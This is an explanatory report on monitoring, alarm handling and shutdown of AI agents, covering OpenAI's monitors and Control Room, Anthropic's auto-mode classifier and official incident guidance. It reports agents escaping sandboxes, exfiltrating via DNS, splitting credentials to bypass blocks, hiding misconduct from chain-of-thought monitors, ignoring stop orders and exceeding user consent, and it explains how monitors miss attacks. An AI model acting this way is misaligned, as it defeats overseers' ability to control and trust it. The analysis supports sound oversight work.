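The reviewer model relies partly on the agent's chain of thought. If an agent writes that it plans to bypass a restriction, the plan is fairly easy to detect. But training can remove this evidence. OpenAI found in earlier research that when a model earned less reward for reasoning that revealed misconduct, it could keep misbehaving and stop writing about it.

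For this reason, OpenAI doesn't lower the reward when its monitors flag an attempt during training, and it keeps the attempt in the training data. The monitoring runs separately, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation. However, an agent that cheats still gets the reward it earned that way, and training will keep reinforcing the cheating unless OpenAI also repairs the task.

Newer models may be harder to monitor even with this precaution. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought compared with previous models. Activation probes are useful here because they don't depend on what the model writes, but they are weak on unfamiliar behaviour, which the random sample is meant to cover.

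OpenAI found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those running on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because it had optimised the monitors' instructions for Sol. But Wijk and colleagues found that Sol sometimes adopts the point of view of the agent whose transcript it is reading. Adding a monitor from a different family of models would be a sensible precaution, since it is less likely to miss the same things.

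### What a 20% overhead means

Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% refers to the computing that monitoring adds to the monitored inference (running a model to produce output), not to a fifth of the company's budget, chips or researchers. If the migration's agents cost $50,000 to run and the same ratio applied, monitoring all their work would add about $10,000, and monitoring half of it would add about $5,000.

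The ratio may not apply, because the overhead depends heavily on the workload. The estimate also seems to date from August, before OpenAI publicly described the full system. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. A company could easily reach that level if it had a large model reread every worker's history after every action, so much of the saving comes from using cheap checks for most work and investigating only a little of it.

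### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested its expanded monitor on records of the Hugging Face incident. The monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's view that the alert would have given staff time to interrupt the agents well before they reached external services.

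The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded monitor after it knew what had happened. The company uses recorded incidents to evaluate and improve its monitors, and it doesn't seem to have said whether it excluded this one when developing the expanded monitor. If engineers adjusted the instructions or thresholds until the monitor caught the July agents, the replay mainly shows that those adjustments worked. Even without deliberate tuning, anyone who designs a monitor after a sandbox escape will naturally make it good at noticing sandbox escapes.

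A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings before trying it on an incident its designers had never seen. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay.

The replay also can't show how people would have responded. An earlier alert would have helped only if its recipients had taken it more seriously than on-call staff took the one in June. OpenAI measures the 30 minutes from the escape, so it isn't clear whether the monitor would have raised an alarm about the message board alone. This uncertainty matters more for the migration, because ten workers could cooperate in ways the company forbade without leaving their sandboxes.

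The escape on 20 September is better evidence because it was a real incident that nobody expected. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but stopping the run by hand then took hours.

Still, this is one success, and it came where OpenAI's monitoring is strongest. OpenAI frequently reviews training runs for its most capable models, and alerts from those runs can page someone at night. The incident also seems to have involved one model acting alone, so it provides little evidence about whether the monitors can detect a group. OpenAI has not published detection rates, and a count of the incidents its monitors caught would leave out any that nobody noticed.

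### Coverage figures that measure different things

A monitor can only catch problems in the activity it reviews. The figures for OpenAI's coverage are percentages of different totals, so they look contradictory.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | 99.9% monitored | Internal coding traffic |
| July | METR, as reported by CNA | About 75–94% eligible for monitoring | Internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
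| October | OpenAI, as reported by Diario TI | All monitored | Training by reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool-using work on models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, plus internal Codex traffic |
| October | OpenAI, as reported by Diario TI | Most monitored | Workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |

In March, OpenAI was counting the work of coding agents its employees used. Its monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents had read and done, except for 0.1% of the work, which came mainly from custom or local setups.

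METR's estimate covers agent traffic from a stronger set of models, four months later. It estimates the share of traffic that the system was set up to review, but the system may not review all of it. The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, which OpenAI says it has patched. However, Diario TI reports that one fix was still under way on 29 October.

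Both figures could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an operator's agent traffic is coding and the monitor covers 99.9% of it. If the other 20% is research with no monitoring, the monitor covers about 80% of all traffic.

The July attack began in unmonitored cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's March figure, that it monitored 99.9% of coding traffic, didn't cover those evaluations, but an employee who knew only that figure could easily have assumed it included the riskiest agents.

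OpenAI later claimed broader coverage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. If that is accurate, it closes the most worrying gap. But even full coverage wouldn't catch all misbehaviour. For example, a monitor that caught 80% of the misbehaviour it reviewed would catch 68% overall if it covered 85% of agents' activity, and would still miss a fifth if it covered all of it.

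Outside assessors may soon publish more about detection. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

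### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other laboratories use similar techniques, but the published work mostly addresses a different problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that also start with activation probes and send suspicious cases to a larger model.

Anthropic's probes use every layer of the model's neural network and classify the user's request together with the answer. They are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer, classify only the request and focus on cyberattacks, which are harder to police. Known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

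Both systems are designed to detect misuse, where a person asks a model for something dangerous. In the migration, nobody has asked for anything dangerous, but an agent may still break a rule while doing legitimate work. The two papers don't address whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probes. They show that large developers find it practical to start with checks that take little compute and investigate later, but they don't show how well Anthropic or Google DeepMind watches its own agents.

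In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents inside several AI developers could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. METR was judging what could happen under the safeguards of the time, and it relied partly on information that the developers supplied.

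### Finding the agent that caused the failure

A monitor may detect an error without showing where it started. When the migration ends with wrong prices in ten modules, the last agent to change each module didn't necessarily cause the error. The company needs to find the original error, or it may restart nine agents that didn't cause it and get the same result.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether AI models could identify the agent and the error responsible for a failure. They collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each record. The decisive error was the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

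The study compared three ways for a model to find an error in a record: reading everything at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Reading everything at once was better for finding the agent, and going step by step was better for finding the step.

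An operator who relied on the best of these methods would blame the wrong agent almost half the time. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that a small model trained specifically for this task beat much larger commercial models on the same benchmark. Some of its training data was made by inserting errors into successful runs, so the correct answer was known in advance.

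Fixing a later mistake in a trace is sometimes more useful than fixing the first. In the pricing example, the decisive error is worker 3's guess, but the orchestrator spread it as fact. Correcting worker 3 would fix this migration, while requiring the orchestrator to label guesses as guesses would also help with the next one.

The company can test its suspicion by going back to a saved point, correcting the guess and running the job again. One successful rerun is weak evidence, because agents don't behave identically each time. OpenAI had the same problem when it replayed its long-running model's failures. The model might not repeat its behaviour, because of randomness and because the copies of the original environment were imperfect. Comparing several reruns with the correction to several without it would give stronger evidence.

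### Monitoring at an ordinary company

Many businesses have relied on people to watch their agents. When agents paused as often as Pan and colleagues found in 2025, a person could notice trouble without much special software. The migration's workers run for much longer, so the company also needs an automated monitor.

An operator's model supplier may provide part of a monitoring system. OpenAI's monitoring service for customers' agents covers models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, and business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. Unlike OpenAI's internal system, the service doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff, so someone at the customer has to read the alerts.

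The service covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those made through the older Chat Completions interface. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain any of a customer's data, the monitor may have less context. The monitor intervenes in individual conversations, so the company in the migration can't count on it to detect a problem spread across eleven of them.

The company doesn't need to check every action equally closely. Partnership on AI suggests considering how much is at stake, whether an action can be undone, and how much freedom the agent has. A worker agent reading documentation needs little more than a log, but one about to delete data needs a check beforehand, because an alarm afterwards won't restore the data.

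The monitor also needs clear rules. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", Arora told The Indian Express, warning that many organisations deploy agents without setting one. The company in the migration has written down three rules. The harness can check that workers change only the new code, and the database log will show whether any of them has opened customer data.

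The ban on messages between workers is the hardest to enforce, because workers have to read one another's code in the shared repository and a comment can carry a message as easily as a note. The company could have a reviewer model search new comments and text files for instructions addressed to other agents, and check which workers open them. That would probably catch worker 2's note but would be less reliable against agents that had learned to communicate more subtly.

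## When should an alarm stop the work, and who decides?

When a monitor flags worker 6, the company in the migration could stop that worker, stop all eleven agents, or let them carry on while somebody checks the log. Even an accurate monitor sometimes flags acceptable behaviour, and a group of agents creates far more chances for such false alarms than a single agent does. Stopping everything at every alarm would therefore sometimes halt the work needlessly, even though it sounds safest.

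### How false alarms add up

Suppose the monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags a small share *f* of the acceptable ones. The chance that it judges one acceptable action correctly is 1 − f, and the chance that it judges *n* of them correctly is (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. This assumes that an error on one action doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

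Assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a worker that takes 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. If all ten workers take 100 actions each, the group has a 63% chance over its 1,000 actions. If every alarm stopped the whole job, most jobs of this size would stop at least once even if no agent broke a rule.

| Assumed false-alarm rate per action | Chance of a false alarm: one worker, 100 actions | Chance of a false alarm: ten workers, 1,000 actions | Average number of false alarms in the job |
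|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 0.4% | 33% | 98% | 4 |

The last row matches a measured rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that approves or blocks an agent's riskier actions in place of the user. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the acceptable ones. If each of those blocks had halted a ten-worker job, almost no job of 1,000 actions would have finished without a halt.

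Real errors are often correlated, because workers in a group do similar things. If the monitor mistakes an ordinary test command for an attack, it will probably do so for every worker that runs the command. In the extreme case, all ten workers take the same 100 actions and the monitor flags the same ones for every worker. The group's chance of a false alarm falls to 9.5%, the same as for one worker, but any false alarm involves all ten. The company would have fewer interruptions, but each would look like ten agents acting together, which is the pattern that should worry it most.

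### Why most alarms can be false

Somebody who has just received an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how often agents go off-script as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose that one trajectory in 10,000 is off-script, and that the monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of acceptable trajectories. All three numbers are assumptions. In a million trajectories the results would be:

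| Stage | Off-script trajectories | Acceptable trajectories | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 100 | 999,900 | Not applicable |
| Flagged once | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged again by an independent review | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

After one review, more than 99% of the alarms are false, because acceptable trajectories are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the off-script ones caught. A second review with the same error rates raises the share of real alarms to about 45%, but the system then misses 19 in 100 off-script trajectories instead of 10.

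The second review helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If it uses the same model, reads the same transcript and repeats every mistake, the share stays at 0.9%. If it clears half of the false alarms, the share rises only to about 1.6%. A reviewer with new evidence, such as the log of the customer database, should do much better than one that rereads the same transcript.

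A monitor that is nearly useless where agents rarely go off-script can be quite good where they do so more often. If one trajectory in 100 were off-script, as might happen in a difficult security test, almost half of the monitor's alarms would be real after a single review. This is one reason a laboratory can justify pausing a risky training run at an alarm that an ordinary business might only log.

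Anthropic published figures for a real two-stage system, the classifier in auto mode. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that Anthropic instructed to err on the side of blocking. Alone, it would have blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions. Only flagged actions go to a slower second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. Adding this stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so they are far from independent.

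The 17% represents about nine misses in 52 cases where Claude had really overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

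A system with good filters may send few alarms to a person. AINews reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations, or at most about one in 10,000, went to human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests of the monitor. If the monitor had sent people 1% of acceptable work, they would have had at least 100,000 cases to review. The low number made human review manageable, but it doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

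### What an alarm should set off

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what happens next. Suppose the monitor flags worker 6 as it is about to query the customer database:

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it and carry on | The company loses almost nothing | Worker 6 can read customer records until somebody checks the log |
| Ask a person first | Worker 6 waits, perhaps overnight | The person can prevent the query, if they read the request properly |
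| Block the action | Worker 6 has to find another way to do legitimate work | The query fails, but worker 6 may try another route |
| Pause first and investigate after | The work stops for as long as the investigation takes | Worker 6 can do no further damage while staff look into it |

A pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds its cost. Suppose a pause costs the company $500. If 0.9% of alarms are real, the pause must prevent more than about $56,000 of harm to be worthwhile. If 45% are real, that threshold falls to about $1,100. A possible leak of customer records might justify a pause even at the higher threshold, while a worker that keeps rerunning a failing test would not.

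How many workers the company pauses matters as much. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a job of 1,000 actions has four false alarms on average. If each takes 30 minutes to clear, pausing only the flagged worker loses two worker-hours in total, while pausing all ten loses twenty. The company should probably stop the whole group only when the evidence points to a shared cause, or when the possible harm is too large to wait and find out.

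Anthropic designed auto mode so that a false alarm usually causes only one retry. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. The session stops for the user's decision only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If no user is present, the harness ends the process instead.

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that three given acceptable actions in a row all trigger false alarms is about one in 16 million. In practice the chance will be much higher, because an agent with a legitimate goal may try three versions of the same command and have each one blocked for the same reason.

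Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, from mid-May 2026. If every block had ended the session, Gusto would have lost about one session in ten. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that auto mode's classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show that unless we also know how many of the blocks were correct.

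Blocking is most useful against a single action that would do immediate damage. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Blocking individual actions is less useful against an agent that keeps trying. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, split a credential in half after it was blocked. So if worker 6 is refused access to a database and then tries two other ways in, the company has good reason to pause it, even though the harness blocked every attempt.

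### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule in August 2026 for its most serious alarms. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the rule had applied in June, the on-call staff who let the test continue would have had to prove that the alert was false, which would have been hard because the agents were scanning the network.

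OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing the activity, so under the rule up to an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything. Someone then has to carry out the stop. That step caused most of the delay in the September escape, so a deadline for the decision would have made little difference there.

The rule also depends on alarms being rare. If 45% of the pages were real, as in the example above, more than half of the three teams' callouts would be false alarms, each of which they would have to disprove within half an hour. That is tolerable with one page a week, but with ten a night, staff would either pause research constantly or start declaring alarms false too readily. OpenAI limited the burden by applying the rule only to its highest-priority alerts. It also started by requiring the monitoring for training and evaluations with tools on models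 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool-using work on Astra.

OpenAI dealt with false alarms on its long-running model by tuning the monitor over time. OpenAI called the first version "deliberately conservative", and it interrupted users more often than necessary. The company has since tried to cut the interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It gave no error rates from before or after, so readers can't check whether the monitor now misses more. In Anthropic's two-stage figures, fewer false alarms came with more misses.

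Giving a monitor better information can reduce missed attacks without necessarily causing more false alarms. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, and Anthropic did not report how the change affected false alarms.

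Starting with strict rules makes particular sense when few people are affected. The company doing the migration could let its monitor interrupt freely on the first module, record which alarms were real, and relax the rules that never caught anything serious. By the time all ten workers are running, it would know its own false-alarm rate and could plan with it.

### Why people approve almost everything

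Asking a person before each risky action is a good safeguard only if the person notices the harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier article on auto mode put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are missing the harmful ones.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a special environment. In each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

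The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the migration, a person who had to approve 1,000 actions would reach 50 prompts with 95% of the approvals still to come.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no live database or colleagues' files to lose, and they knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that rarely pause can do more work. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more code changes for review. Still, human approval would have to improve a lot on a catch rate of 13.6% to match the classifier.

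Some users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. So a company that requires approval for every step may have less oversight than one that requires it only for important steps.

People look more closely at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the agent intends to achieve, while a single command may mean little to someone who hasn't followed the work. In the migration, an engineer would be more likely to object to a plan to "use live customer records as test data" than to the command that edits the settings file.

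Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

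Auto mode's misses add up over long jobs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant confirmation requests cause fatigue and that auto mode is better, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. If agents attempted ten such commands during a project, and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 69%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

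### From approving to interrupting

An experienced user may supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%.

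Anthropic sees this as a shift in strategy, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when needed. The Decoder was less impressed, and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, and the reasons for interrupting don't show which is better. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these interruptions necessarily involved an agent breaking a rule.

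A person also has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. With ten agents running at once, one person could watch each for only a few minutes of every hour.

Agents sometimes stop on their own to ask a question. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on those complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This is useful, but operators can't rely on it. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and most of the Hugging Face agents kept going when their tasks were impossible.

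Human attention may be better spent on approving only irreversible actions, which seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures are rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see its customers' whole systems. But if 0.8% held in the migration, only eight of 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and a person who had to approve eight might well read them all. The harness would have to detect those eight, which is fairly easy when a command explicitly deletes a database but harder when a script deletes one as a side effect.

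### Who can stop the work, and who can restart it

In many systems, including OpenAI's for its long-running model, the user who started an agent also decides whether it continues after an alarm. This is efficient because the user knows the task best. But the user also wants the task finished, which is a reason to have someone else decide after a serious alarm.

Customers have less discretion when OpenAI's monitoring service stops their agents. OpenAI tells them not to retry the blocked work automatically. A company could easily break this rule by accident. For example, if the orchestrator in the migration reassigns any task that fails, it will give worker 6's blocked task to worker 7.

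It is also easy to lose track of who authorised a task within a group of agents. A worker receives the orchestrator's instructions where a single agent would receive the user's, so a monitor that follows only the worker would treat everything the orchestrator requested as authorised. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still clear that an agent made the choice, and can refuse the task then. It checks again when the worker returns its results, but at that stage it only adds a warning.

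The company could set similar rules. The harness would pause a worker as soon as it tried to open customer data, and any engineer could stop the whole job without asking permission. Restarting after such an alarm would need approval from a named person outside the migration team. The orchestrator could neither stop the job nor restart it on its own authority. It makes sense to let more people stop the work than restart it, because a mistaken stop delays the work, while a mistaken restart repeats the problem with the company's approval.

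None of this helps with an agent that nobody knows about, which may have no monitor and probably has no one assigned to stop it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems and that 65% of respondents had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the past year.

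Like Sinch's 74%, the 65% is not a rate of halts, and some of the incidents may not have led to one. Token Security, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, is a security company. It argues that older security controls don't work for agents, so it benefits if the results look alarming.

### What governments ask for

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* gives the most specific official advice on stopping agents. The US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) published it on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, so the guide also covers today's agents. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those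 who deploy such agents.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. Worker 6's use of customer data would probably qualify. A worker stuck in a loop would not, and neither would one that followed instructions planted by an attacker, because the attacker instructed it. The definition doesn't require harm to an outside party, so a company could have a control incident entirely within its own systems.

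NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to plan their responses to particular scenarios in advance and have software carry them out automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also have a shutdown policy for when the monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. People should decide whether to restart the work, and it should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the operator should record both the decision and the risk it accepted.

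The guide's recommendation to shut down the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones could cause many halts. In the migration, all ten workers count as similar because they run on the same model with the same permissions. If the company followed the recommendation for every alarm, a false alarm about worker 6 would stop the whole job. The agencies' advice concerns incidents and near-misses, which limits the problem, and they say that some practices may depend on severity. But they leave severity scores to future work, so each operator has to decide for itself which alarms justify a shutdown.

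Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has also warned that an organisation may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension" if it can't see how far an incident has spread. Good records allow a smaller halt. If the trace shows that only worker 6 opened the settings file with the database address, the company has much less reason to stop the other nine.

Earlier guidance covers ordinary businesses more directly. On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes more than 100 recommendations for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The agencies advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and treat human oversight as a prerequisite. This guidance is also voluntary,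 and the NSA says only that organisations are "encouraged" to adopt it.

Voluntary advice can still have legal consequences. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. This prediction comes from lawyers, and no court appears to have tested it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance, after workshop participants warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react.

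The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet. Even when they do, using agents to move a company's code to a new system would not normally count as high-risk, and the company would still have to decide for itself who can stop them.

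## How can agents be stopped and restarted without losing the project?

Once someone decides to stop worker 6 in the company's migration, the stop has to work even if worker 6 ignores it, and it should disrupt the other nine workers as little as possible.

### Five places where a stop can act

The company can tell worker 6 to stop, or it can take away the worker's tools, model, access rights or connections, but each method leaves something running.

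| Where the stop acts | What the company does | What can carry on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells worker 6 to stop | Everything, if worker 6 loses or overrides the message |
| Harness | Refuses worker 6's tool calls, or ends its program | Commands and scripts that worker 6 already started |
| Model output | Refuses worker 6's requests to the model | The harness, running scripts and file transfers |
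| Credentials and permissions | Withdraws worker 6's access key | Work that doesn't need the key, and connections that are already open |
| Network | Blocks worker 6's connections | Work inside the sandbox, and the spread of anything already sent out |

An instruction is the weakest method because it works only if the agent follows it. The OpenClaw agent, for example, kept deleting email after its owner told it to stop. In a group, another agent's message may also contradict the instruction. But an instruction is the only method that lets an agent save its file, release its locks and report what it was doing before it stops. If worker 6 is only stuck in a loop, the company could ask it to stop, give it two minutes and then cut it off, but if it's reading customer records, the company should cut it off immediately.

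The other four methods are more reliable because they don't depend on the agent's compliance. A model can't run commands without a harness, and the company doesn't have to work out whether worker 6 is confused, determined or following another agent's note. However, the control has to be out of the agent's reach, because if worker 6 can edit the harness's settings or issue itself a new key, the company is again relying on worker 6 to comply.

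Ending worker 6's program may not end a script it started in the background, so the company should shut down the whole sandbox. Withdrawing the access key can also stop the script the next time it needs the key. But many services check a key once and then issue a temporary pass, often valid for about an hour, and the company has to cancel that too. If all eleven agents share one key, withdrawing it cuts them all off.

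Network blocks tend to have gaps. In September, OpenAI's supposedly isolated training environment still allowed DNS lookups, which translate website names into numeric addresses. The name being looked up can contain a short message. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the model exploited a DNS misconfiguration, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it used these lookups to contact the outside chatbot.

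For a serious alarm, the company should therefore use several methods in sequence. With worker 6, it would first close the database connection, since that ends the harm whatever is causing it. It would then cut off the model, and finally freeze the sandbox so that investigators can examine it.

### How Control Room works

OpenAI built Control Room to cut off model output. The company's post *Control Room* (9 November 2026) describes a central system connecting every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

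According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a researcher who wants to run agents must first link the job to an approved safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The job's code then requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.

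A person or a monitor stops the job by sending Control Room an order with that identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines reject its later requests. The Insider reports that a monitoring model runs during the training of every frontier model and can give this order itself.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines rather than in the code of each research job. Researchers write that code in many places and keep changing it, so one faulty version could leave a job without a working stop. The inference engines use fewer, more uniform pieces of code, which leaves OpenAI less to verify. According to The Insider, OpenAI also looks continually for models running outside the system. This search is necessary because those models don't send their requests to Control Room, so it can't refuse them.

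### Why it takes up to 35 seconds

Checking every request with Control Room would create a huge amount of traffic, so the engines store recent permissions and reuse them for a short time. In a made-up example, an engine that handled 100 requests a second for one job and reused each permission for 30 seconds would check once instead of 3,000 times. The drawback is that an engine with a stored permission can keep producing output after somebody stops the job.

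OpenAI puts the maximum delay at 35 seconds and is trying to reduce it to zero. If one engine's permission expires at a random point within the 35 seconds, the average delay is 17.5 seconds. A large job will usually take close to the maximum, because it hasn't fully stopped until its last engine stops. If a job uses ten engines whose permissions expire independently, the last one stops after about 32 seconds on average.

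That is fast for a person but slow compared with an agent. In the earlier trace, worker 6 ran its tests against the customer database at 10:32:15. With a 35-second delay, somebody would have had to order the stop by 10:31:40 to be sure of preventing that, when worker 6 had only read a settings file and hadn't broken any rule.

### What happens when Control Room fails

Control Room is fail-closed, so if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. According to The Insider's account, this applies to sabotage as well as ordinary faults. In November, by the same account, the rule already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

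The July incident, in which agents overloaded OpenAI's package service until it failed, shows why this is sensible. If overloading the control system freed agents from control, they could escape without trying to. With a fail-closed system, an overload would only cut off their own supply of model output.

They would also cut off everyone else's. A control system that worked 99.9% of the time would still be down for almost nine hours a year, stopping every research job that depended on it. OpenAI has accepted this risk for its research. A hospital or payment company might want a different arrangement, such as letting agents continue read-only work while the control system is down.

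### What Control Room doesn't cover

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order to stop. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert. Even with Control Room, the run could have continued through that delay and the time taken to decide, then for up to 35 seconds more.

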